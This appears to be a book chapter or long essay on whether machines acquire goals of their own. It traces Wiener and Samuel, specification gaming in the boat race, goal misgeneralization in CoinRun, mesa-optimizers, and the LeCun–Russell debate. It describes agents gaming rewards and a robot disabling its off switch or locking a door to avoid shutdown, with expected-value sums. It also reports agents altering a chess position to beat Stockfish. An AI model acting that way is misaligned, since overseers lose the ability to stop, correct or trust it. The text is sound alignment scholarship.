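Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He wrote that people take this to mean a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and so they dismiss the dangers.

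His main evidence was the checkers program, which he said could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, slightly longer than Samuel reported. He concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. He admitted that the list of factors they could consider was rigid, but people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and in how they weighted the factors.

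Wiener accepted that people might eventually work out how any machine behaves, but he saw no reason to expect them to do so in much less time than the machine needs to act. This is almost the same as the distinction between determined and predictable behaviour. Wiener concluded that a switch that stops the machine can prevent a disaster only if someone knows in time that it is needed, and a fast machine may have finished its task before anyone understands what it is doing.

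The checkers program supports only part of Wiener's argument. Although Samuel lost games to the program, he could still stop it, change how far it looked ahead, or restore an earlier set of weights by hand. Moves usually took about 30 seconds, and the worst possible outcome was losing a game. Wiener was right that learning made the program's behaviour harder for Samuel to predict, but his conclusion about control depends on cases in which a machine acts faster than people can follow and its mistakes are serious.

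In nearly all the cases Wiener had in mind, the machine does what people told it to do. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learns strategy from a war game sacrifices everything its country cares about to win on points. In a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener had held this view since at least 1949, when he predicted in a draft for the New York Times that machines would do what we ask them to do rather than what we ought to ask. Pessimists Archive's newsletter article *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the draft.

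Wiener's 1960 article also discusses slavery. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their duller Roman masters, and that machines would come closer to dominating people as they improved. This worry differs from the one about the factory because a slave has purposes of his own to begin with. The checkers program provides no evidence for it, since its play improved enormously and it never showed any sign of having a goal other than winning at checkers.

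### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in Science that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He also wrote that, "Wiener to the contrary", nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*.

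The idea of *subsidiary intentions* is the most useful part of Samuel's reply, because it leaves room for learning. His own program is an example. Its main goal was to win, and piece advantage represented that goal during play. His 1959 paper describes the lesser terms as measuring "intermediate goals", which show that the game is going in the right direction. When the program learned to give a high weight to controlling the centre with its kings, it acquired an aim that Samuel had not chosen. But it did so by a rule he had written, and only because centre control seemed to help it win. Cochrane's footballer, who runs past a defender in order to score, illustrates the same idea more than sixty years later.

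Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in is harder to defend. He put in a list of terms and a procedure for weighting them. According to his own summary of the experiment, he did not put in the correct signs and weights because he did not know them. His claim could be defended using Turing's two kinds of rules, since Samuel supplied all the permanent rules and the games supplied the temporary ones. But the temporary rules determined how the program played and made it better than Samuel.

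Calling a subsidiary intention "derived" can also mean either that it follows from the programmer's instructions or that the programmer would accept it if told of it. In checkers the two meanings rarely conflict, because Samuel would not have minded any way of winning within the rules. In the bottle factory, however, making six months' worth of unsaleable bottles follows from the instruction to maximise output, but the owner would have forbidden it. Samuel correctly explains where this aim came from, but his explanation does not protect the owner. The two men were largely addressing different questions here. Samuel was denying that machines have wills, while Wiener was describing a factory that would go bankrupt even if its machine had no will.

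Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He left out a third possibility, which List's argument about free will allows for, that a creature can have a will even though its actions have mechanical causes. This doesn't show that the checkers program had a will, but it does mean that Samuel needed a better reason for denying it than the fact that the program followed rules.

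### Wiener's answer

Wiener returned to the program in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about machines and religion. In it he asks whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. He agrees that in one sense Samuel built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argues that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have beaten it easily, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently.

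This argument proves less than it seems to. A player can know exactly how an opponent plays and still be unable to win. For example, anyone can learn the complete strategy of a perfect noughts-and-crosses player, but that player will still never lose. Samuel could have known every weight in his program and still lost because he couldn't do its arithmetic for thousands of positions in his head. A hand-coded chess program can beat its programmer for the same reason. The weights Samuel printed are better evidence that learning had produced habits he did not foresee. The leading terms changed from game to game, and many of the signs he started with turned out to be wrong.

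Wiener's comparison between fixed and learning opponents is more convincing. Against a machine with a fixed table of values, he says, a trick that has worked once will always work, so a few games are enough to find its weak point. A learning machine may change the relative importance of three factors from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2 after reviewing its games, so the old trick may fail. Learning therefore makes a machine harder to predict from its past behaviour as well as from its design. But the opponent can learn too, and Wiener concedes that Samuel was able to beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice.

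He concedes more about goals. He writes that a machine can learn a game only if there is an objective test of success, as there is in checkers, where the result is never in doubt. He contrasts this with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. Samuel could have agreed with this account, in which people supply the test of success and the machine improves at meeting it.

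Samuel (1981) did not soften, though, when he commented on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. But he praised the earlier paper, in which Wiener had said the dangers of machines came from human stupidity embodied in them, not from "an independent will". Samuel thought this was still true, even though computers had become far more complex than Wiener had expected. The bottle factory in the article Samuel disliked is a good example of such a danger.

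The evidence suggests that the checkers program pursued Samuel's goal. The program had a goal in the behavioural sense, since it worked towards a win against a variety of opponents, and knowing this helps to predict its play. It also had one in the represented sense, more clearly than a thermostat does, because a number inside it stood for being ahead in the game, and it compared the positions that different moves would lead to before choosing one. But Samuel had written this goal into a term that learning could not change, and he could have made the program good at losing by reversing one sign.

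For the same reason, his reply does not automatically extend to later learning systems. Their makers often cannot write the goal as a fixed term that keeps steering the finished system. They can only reward success during training, and the weights may come to encode some other goal that happened to earn the same reward.

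## The CoinRun agent, which learned a goal nobody had set

A learning system can end up with the wrong goal because its makers rewarded the wrong thing, or because it learned to pursue something else even though they rewarded the right thing. The best-known example of a wrong reward is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. Researchers later trained an agent on another video game, CoinRun, with a correct reward, and it still learned to do something else. CoinRun is the harder case for a defender of the four-step argument, because the boat-racing agent pursued the reward its makers had specified.

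### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

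The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Some invented numbers show how circling can score more than finishing the course. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and a boat that completes the course in two minutes hits 40 of them, for 400 points. If one circle of the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets, a boat that circles for two minutes scores 600. DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to the points for targets, which were a *shaping reward*, given to an agent for steps on the way to the real goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour scores highest. A safer kind, in its simplest form, gives points for progress and takes away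 the same number when the boat loses ground, so a full circle adds nothing to the score.

Researchers call this kind of failure *specification gaming*. Wiener's bottle factory is an imaginary example of it, and Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions covers it well, since circling follows from the instruction to score points. The circling surprised the people at OpenAI, but they could have foreseen it by comparing the points available in the lagoon with those on the course. They had chosen the score as the reward, so the goal was theirs in that sense, though it was not the goal they had in mind.

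### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They wanted the agent to collect the coin, so this reward had no loophole like the one in the boat race.

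The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels generated by a program. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, as in the standard game. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably.

The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent would have died or got stuck.

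The coin still had some effect on the agent's behaviour. An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed it less often than that, even though it had trained only with the coin at the end of the level.

They also trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of just 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly improved the results, and larger shares improved them further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

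Variety helped less in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was later put elsewhere. When they trained it with the cheese placed at random in an area around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the area was quite large. It would have been hard to guess from the two designs that a little variety would be enough in one game but not in the other.

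More rewards may not be the only remedy. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, but received no information about reward there. It used a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") and reportedly learned to go for the coin.

### What the agent's value estimates showed

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the CoinRun agent. It had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. During training, a move became more likely if it turned out better than the critic had estimated. After training, the actor chose the moves without the critic.

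The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. When they traced which parts of the image affected the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

These results suggested that the agent had learned to go to the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable to test this. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been aiming for the same place, the agent would have stopped there or come back. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

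The makers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. In training, getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right had all taken the agent to the same place.

### Why the reward left the goal open

If the researchers had instead given the agent 10 points for reaching the end of the level, it would have received the same points at the same moments, because every training level had its coin there. With the same random draws, training would have produced exactly the same weights, so no one could tell from the weights alone which of the two rewards the researchers had written.

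A program with two weights shows how a learner can settle on the wrong one. It predicts the reward from two signals, *c* for the coin and *e* for the end of the level:

Prediction = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*e*

Suppose the wall is large and registers three times as strongly as the coin. At the end of every training level, *c* = 1, *e* = 3 and the reward is 10, so any weights for which *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 10 predict the reward perfectly. Both weights start at 0, and training moves each in proportion to the strength of its signal, so the second grows three times as fast as the first until they settle at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3.

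| What the program sees | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | 10 | 10 |
| Coin somewhere else | 1 | 10 |
| End of the level without a coin | 9 | 0 |

If the coin had registered three times as strongly as the wall, the program would have predicted 9 for the coin alone and 1 for the end alone, with the same code and the same reward.

If training also includes one example in which the coin is away from the end, so that *c* = 1, *e* = 0 and the reward is 10, only *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0 fit both examples, and enough training will reach those values. This helps explain how a small share of moved coins could make such a difference, although a real network is far more complicated.

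Nobody can do this calculation for a large network, so researchers have only rules of thumb. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn, for example because they involve simpler features or turn up more often. This rule does not always predict which substitute a network will learn. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour rather than shape, but the opposite result would have seemed equally plausible beforehand.

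The general kind of failure was easier to foresee. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go for the doors or for the red objects. Someone who had read this and knew where the coins were could have predicted that the CoinRun agent might run past a moved coin, but the researchers had to train and test it to find out whether it would.

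The result also counts against Samuel and Cochrane's claim that a machine's lesser aims always derive from people's aims. During training, running to the end served the purpose of getting the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent kept running to the end even though this no longer served that purpose.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

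A defender can correctly reply that the makers caused all this by their choice of levels, which is a good reason to hold them responsible if something goes wrong. But step 4 is the claim that the goals are the makers' own, and nobody had asked for an agent that collects useless keys.

### What training selects for and what a system seeks

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a system has been optimised *to do* and what, if anything, it optimises *for*. A bottle cap, their example, keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. They count a system as an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results are not enough to show that a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on how the system works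 internally.

Samuel's checkers program was an optimiser in this sense, but Samuel wrote the search himself and fixed the piece-advantage term by hand. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training might produce a network that does this kind of search without anyone having programmed it to. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective would be whatever had led to good scores in training. The makers' reward plays no part in choosing actions once training is over, so in a new situation the network would pursue its own objective even where that differed from the reward.

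Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. People care about food, love and many other things instead, and some decide not to have children. The comparison is offered only as an analogy, but it at least shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that seek another.

The CoinRun agent behaves like the agent in the red-door example, but that does not make it a learned optimiser. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate one. The agent might be like a bottle cap, which keeps liquid in without optimising anything itself.

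Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the common expectation that a system trained with rewards will come to seek reward itself. The essay concerns *policy-gradient* methods, the family of training methods that produced the CoinRun agent. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Turner would call the robot a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose a button press over binning rubbish when it could have only one of them.

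Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies the reward just as strongly as it selects for getting the reward. If the agent's target is the only red object in the level, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner is responding to the objection that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, and a system that seeks reward should get the most. CoinRun supports his reply, since the agent learned to do something that had accompanied the reward and kept doing it when the reward was elsewhere. The boat is also consistent with it, because an agent that simply sought targets would have circled the lagoon too.

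Turner's argument has limits. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer known as gwern that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program built to choose the plan with the highest predicted reward does seek reward. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed systems that begin as language models, which matters more now than it did in 2022. The CoinRun agent started with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has read a great deal about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Training may therefore strengthen a tendency to seek reward that the model already has.

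### A goal or a habit?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that "goal" is just a convenient word for the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way.

The agent had a goal in the behavioural sense, because it reached the end of many different levels, but the experiments give little reason to think it had one in the represented sense. It had no memory, even of the previous picture, so each move depended only on what was on the screen. One might expect an agent whose destination was the wall to stop there, but this one did not. It always started on the left, so nobody saw whether it would turn round to reach an end behind it.

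The maze agent's behaviour is harder to explain as a habit, because the route to the top right corner often leads down or to the left first. An agent that only moved up and right would soon get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal or following a fixed rule. They calculate how probable its path through a grid would be if it were heading for a particular square, averaged over all the squares it might be heading for. They compare this with the path's probability if the system followed a fixed rule that responded only to what was directly in front of it. They tested the method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that went efficiently to the wrong square were millions of times more probable if the system had a goal than if it followed a fixed rule. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, a fixed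 rule was the more likely explanation, and the probability of a goal was about 7%.

This shows that pursuing the wrong goal can look quite different from incompetence. It is weaker evidence against habit as an explanation, because the fixed rules could respond only to the next square. A table listing the right move for every square would reproduce the efficient paths, and many people would call such a table a set of habits. The researchers also concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun agent.

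Two other tests would give better evidence. One is to change the route but keep the outcome, for example by putting the end of the level on the left. A system that still gets there has more than a habit of moving right, although one that fails may just lack the skill to play a reversed level. The other is to find where the system encodes the outcome, change that encoding, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. If it does, the encoding steers the behaviour, as a goal in the represented sense must.

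Arghal and colleagues tried both on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that fetched keys in text mazes. They reflected and rotated the mazes, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the target. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so a preference for one direction cannot explain its success.

On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves in the real maze were right according to the rough map that the researchers had decoded from its internal activity. In these cases, the model may have been heading for the target using an inaccurate internal map. Some of the agreement must be chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

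The researchers could also predict some of the model's moves from its activity. They predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases using activity from before it began to reason in words, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Using activity from after the reasoning, they could predict the next move more often, 66% of the time instead of 42%, but long sequences less often.

Changing the encoding worked less well. The researchers took the model's internal activity from a version of the maze in which the target or the model's position was different, and copied it into the model. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once and at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. They conclude that a causal link between the map and the behaviour has not yet been established.

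Irrelevant objects also affected the model's behaviour. When two equally short routes led to the target and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the target in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Even so, the evidence that the model represented a goal is much stronger than it is for the CoinRun agent. The source of the goal is also clearer, because the researchers had stated the goal in the model's instructions.

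### Designs that are meant to have no goals

If training can produce goals that nobody set, one response is to design a learner with no goals. In Arbital's *Optimization and goals*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how this might fail.

His imaginary agent has two learned parts. One chooses actions based on the agent's memory, and the other updates the memory after each observation. People score each action by how much they approve of it at that moment, ignoring its later consequences. The part that chooses actions picks whatever people would approve of most, so it cannot make long-term plans.

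The problem comes from the memory. Training adjusts both parts to raise total approval over time, and a good memory has to keep what will be useful later. A powerful enough learner would therefore update its memory by predicting which contents lead to the most future approval. During training, the agent learns from recordings, so what it remembers has no effect on what happens next, but in use its memory affects its actions, which affect the world.

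Suppose a written note of some fact would help the agent, but nobody has asked it to write one. If it falsely "remembers" a request, it will write the note. Suppose, for illustration, that writing the note loses the agent one point of approval on each of three steps, and that the note later gains it one point on each of ten occasions. The false memory then gains the agent seven points overall. Christiano gives a deliberately absurd extreme example, in which the agent falsely remembers being asked to build another AI devoted to maximising its approval.

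This is a thought experiment about a system far more capable than any of its type at the time. Turner's argument is a reason to doubt it, because nothing in the training on recordings would have strengthened a tendency to use memory to influence the world. Christiano would answer that a good general learner notices such patterns once it is in use, and already acts on many similar ones. They disagree about whether the memory part would be a collection of useful habits or a real planner that aims at future approval. Christiano expects that a weak system would have no goals and that a very strong one might, but he does not know whether goals would appear before or after human-level ability.

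He considers several remedies. Designers could train the memory to be useful only for the next step, but it might then be poor at keeping what matters later. They could have people approve each change to the memory, but those people would have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. Designers could also assume that any intelligent system will have goals, which he thinks is premature, or put the problem off until it arises.

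Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have a more detailed proposal. Their Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. They call it *disinterested* because its training is meant to give it no stake in what its answers bring about. The main conditions are:

- The training data must keep facts apart from claims. A direct measurement goes in as a fact, but most text goes in as a record that somebody said something. The Predictor should then learn to explain people's wishes without imitating them.
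- Training must aim at the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. Statisticians call these probabilities the *Bayesian posterior*.
- Nobody may reward or select versions of the Predictor for the effects that their answers have on the world.
- The Predictor must keep no memory from one question to the next.
- Separate code, which people can inspect, must withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

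The ban on memory between questions removes the part that went wrong in Christiano's example. Aiming at the posterior would also help with CoinRun's problem. If every coin in the data lies at the end of a level, an ideal Bayesian predictor gives some probability to the reward being for getting the coin and some to it being for reaching the end, and its answers about a moved coin reflect that uncertainty.

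A real network would only approximate this ideal, and an imperfect one might still contain a learned optimiser. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit despite the safeguards:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group the possible Predictors before training by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

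The inequality is easy to prove, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

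We should not expect errors to be independent if they have a common cause. The CoinRun agent ran past coins in level after level because of one thing it had learned, even though no part of its reward had favoured the end of the level over the coin. A mistake can therefore be common even when the training signal did not favour it. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this problem by saying that training must include many of the safety questions that a dangerous Predictor would have to get wrong, so that its errors would count against it. This is like adding levels in which the coin has been moved, and it should help to the extent that the training questions resemble the dangerous situations.

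They acknowledge that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice, and that they have not formally shown *R* to be small in any specific scenario. They describe what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for it. They also acknowledge that a network might hold knowledge it cannot put into words, so asking it to explain itself may not reveal everything that affects its answers. Their requirement that training be neutral about consequences is hard to check from the outside.

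The guarantee would also cover only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect people to use it inside larger systems that search for information, run tools or act, and those systems can have goals even if the Predictor has none.

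## The coffee-fetching robot, and whether a machine without drives would protect itself

A robot built to fetch coffee must have a goal, at least in the behavioural sense, but it might seem to have no reason to protect itself. People fear death and compete for status because ancestors who did so left more descendants than their rivals, and machines did not evolve this way. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American opinion piece by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, makes this argument. It says that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued along similar lines.

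This argument supports step 4 better than the observation that a computer follows its program. The argument explains where creatures' drives come from, and it applies to learning systems as much as to hand-coded ones. But it rules out only one source of self-protection. A machine might also protect itself because doing so helps with its task, or because it learned from the writings of people, who evolved to protect themselves.

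LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several well-known AI researchers argued about it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

### Russell's coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. The best solution includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Russell had made the same point in an earlier interview, when he said that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

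In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, there is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch the robot off first, and the time and effort of disabling the switch take 0.01 off that value.

| Choice | Chance of delivering the coffee | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

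A robot that picks the option with the higher expected value disables the switch. More generally, suppose the task is worth *V*, the chance of shutdown is *p*, and disabling the switch reduces the value by *c*. The robot disables the switch whenever *pV* is greater than *c*.

Russell wrote that his robot would press its button however small the chance of a shutdown. That is true only if pressing the button carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the robot doesn't press the button when the chance is below 1%. It also doesn't press the button if a second robot is ready to deliver the coffee, because the coffee would arrive even after a shutdown. An animal afraid of dying would still be afraid if it had a replacement. The robot's survival has value in the calculation only as a means to coffee, so protecting itself is purely an instrumental goal.

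Disabling the switch is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, since it serves the goal of fetching coffee. Russell's example therefore doesn't refute the claim that a machine's goals come from people. But, as in Wiener's bottle factory, supplying the goal doesn't protect the owner from what the machine does to achieve it.

If the robot really chooses its actions by such a sum, its behaviour is also easy to predict, because anyone who knows the reward and the robot's options can do the sum beforehand. The CoinRun agent didn't choose its actions this way. Similarly, LeCun wrote that nearly all AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. He thought that machines that devised new strategies for reaching an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but that nobody had a good design for one that could do so in the real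 world.

### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun had several replies to the coffee problem. He first argued that the robot's motive for self-protection disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. He also said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes.

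In the example, the safeguard can be any penalty above 0.04 for disabling the switch. With a penalty of 0.05, disabling the switch is worth 0.94 and leaving it alone is worth 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone.

But a penalty that works for one cup may be too small for a longer job. Although LeCun is right that the robot's motive to disable its off switch ends with the task, the motive is stronger when the task is longer. Suppose the robot must fetch one coffee a day for 100 days, and each day there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver about 19 coffees. If it disables the switch on the first day, it delivers all 100. To deter it, the penalty has to be worth more than about 81 coffees.

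Designers could instead choose an enormous penalty, say a million points. If the robot had a one in 500,000 chance of knocking the switch by accident on its way to the kitchen, it would lose 2 points on average by going, which is more than the coffee is worth, so it would stay where it was. Designers could fix this too, for example by penalising only deliberate interference, but they would then have to define "deliberate" in terms the robot can apply.

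Russell's main answer was that penalties cover only what the designers thought to list. Suppose they have penalised tampering with the switch, but the robot can lock the kitchen door, which takes 0.02 off its score and stops anyone from reaching the switch in time. Locking the door is worth 0.98, more than either of the other choices. Russell compared such gaps to what economists call externalities, the things a system damages because its objective leaves them out. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but he thought it would be much harder to set a penalty for a machine's manipulation of what people want and believe.

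LeCun's other safeguard was a way to add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong. Facebook, he said, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this supported his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they emerged.

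The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed objective, a notable concession by LeCun to the critics of step 3. LeCun concluded that people must be able to update objectives, and he thought this would be far easier with machines than with humans because engineers can change a machine directly. But a robot that aims to fetch coffee has the same reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent a shutdown. Correcting the objective after something goes wrong works well for an app that its managers can edit at will, but is less certain to work for a machine that can interfere with the edit.

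Russell's own proposal was to stop giving machines a fixed objective that they treat as certain. To see why this could help, suppose that in 95% of cases the coffee is worth 1 and nobody touches the switch. In the other 5%, someone has noticed that the robot is about to do harm worth −2 and reaches for the switch. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.95, but disabling it is now worth only 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.84. The robot leaves the switch alone without any penalty, because a person reaching for it is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. But if the robot calculates that people who reach for the switch are usually wrong, it again has a reason to disable it.

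### Zador's objection and Bengio's summary

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that is not all-powerful runs a serious risk of retaliation if it attacks people, who could also build other robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had described one particular problem and stated its solution correctly, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid. Zador replied that 642 and −638 are likewise a correct answer when the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, but not a natural one.

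In the example's terms, Zador was arguing that *c*, the penalty for disabling the switch, is large. If it is more than 0.05 because people are likely to notice and retaliate, the robot leaves the switch alone. He was right that a toy problem can't be used to estimate how large such penalties are in the world, and Russell was right that the result does not require any emotion. LeCun added that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans, which are clever but solitary, would try to dominate others. That is some evidence about apes, but it is harder to apply to a machine that always takes the highest-scoring option, because it will do so whether that option leads by 0.04 or by 4.

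Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind the Predictor described above, summed up the exchange while it was still going on. He thought it was mainly about whether people can close the gap between a machine's objective and what they value. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was unwilling to take even that risk with humanity's existence. Bengio also worried that even if good safeguards exist, someone may leave them out through carelessness or a desire for power, a problem neither side had discussed much.

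### What the machine is able to consider

Another argument that machines without goals of their own wouldn't protect themselves concerns the options open to them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess program could come to resist being turned off, because it can't win a game while it is off. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, replies that this makes no sense. People define the moves a chess program searches through, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power only lets it search further through chess positions, none of which includes an off switch.

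This is true of Samuel's program and of every ordinary chess program since. Russell's robot disables its switch only because he listed that among its actions. The post concedes that a chess-playing machine whose strategies could include actions outside the game might well find the actions Omohundro feared, and compares this to teaching chess to an armed military drone.

Language-model agents are much closer to that case, because they can write and run commands. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which such agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some occasionally altered the stored position in their own favour, especially when the testers had told them they could not win by normal play. So the post's argument holds for machines with a closed list of moves, but the exception it concedes covers the agents that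 companies now sell.

### From coffee to nearly any goal

Like the coffee-fetching robot, a robot that had to water plants or prove theorems would achieve less if someone switched it off. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a wide range of final goals lead to similar instrumental ones. Omohundro's list of these instrumental goals consisted of becoming more efficient, keeping one's goal unchanged, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the thesis. The article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates it with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Even without knowing the machine's purpose, an explorer who found one could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because many different purposes call for such a machine.

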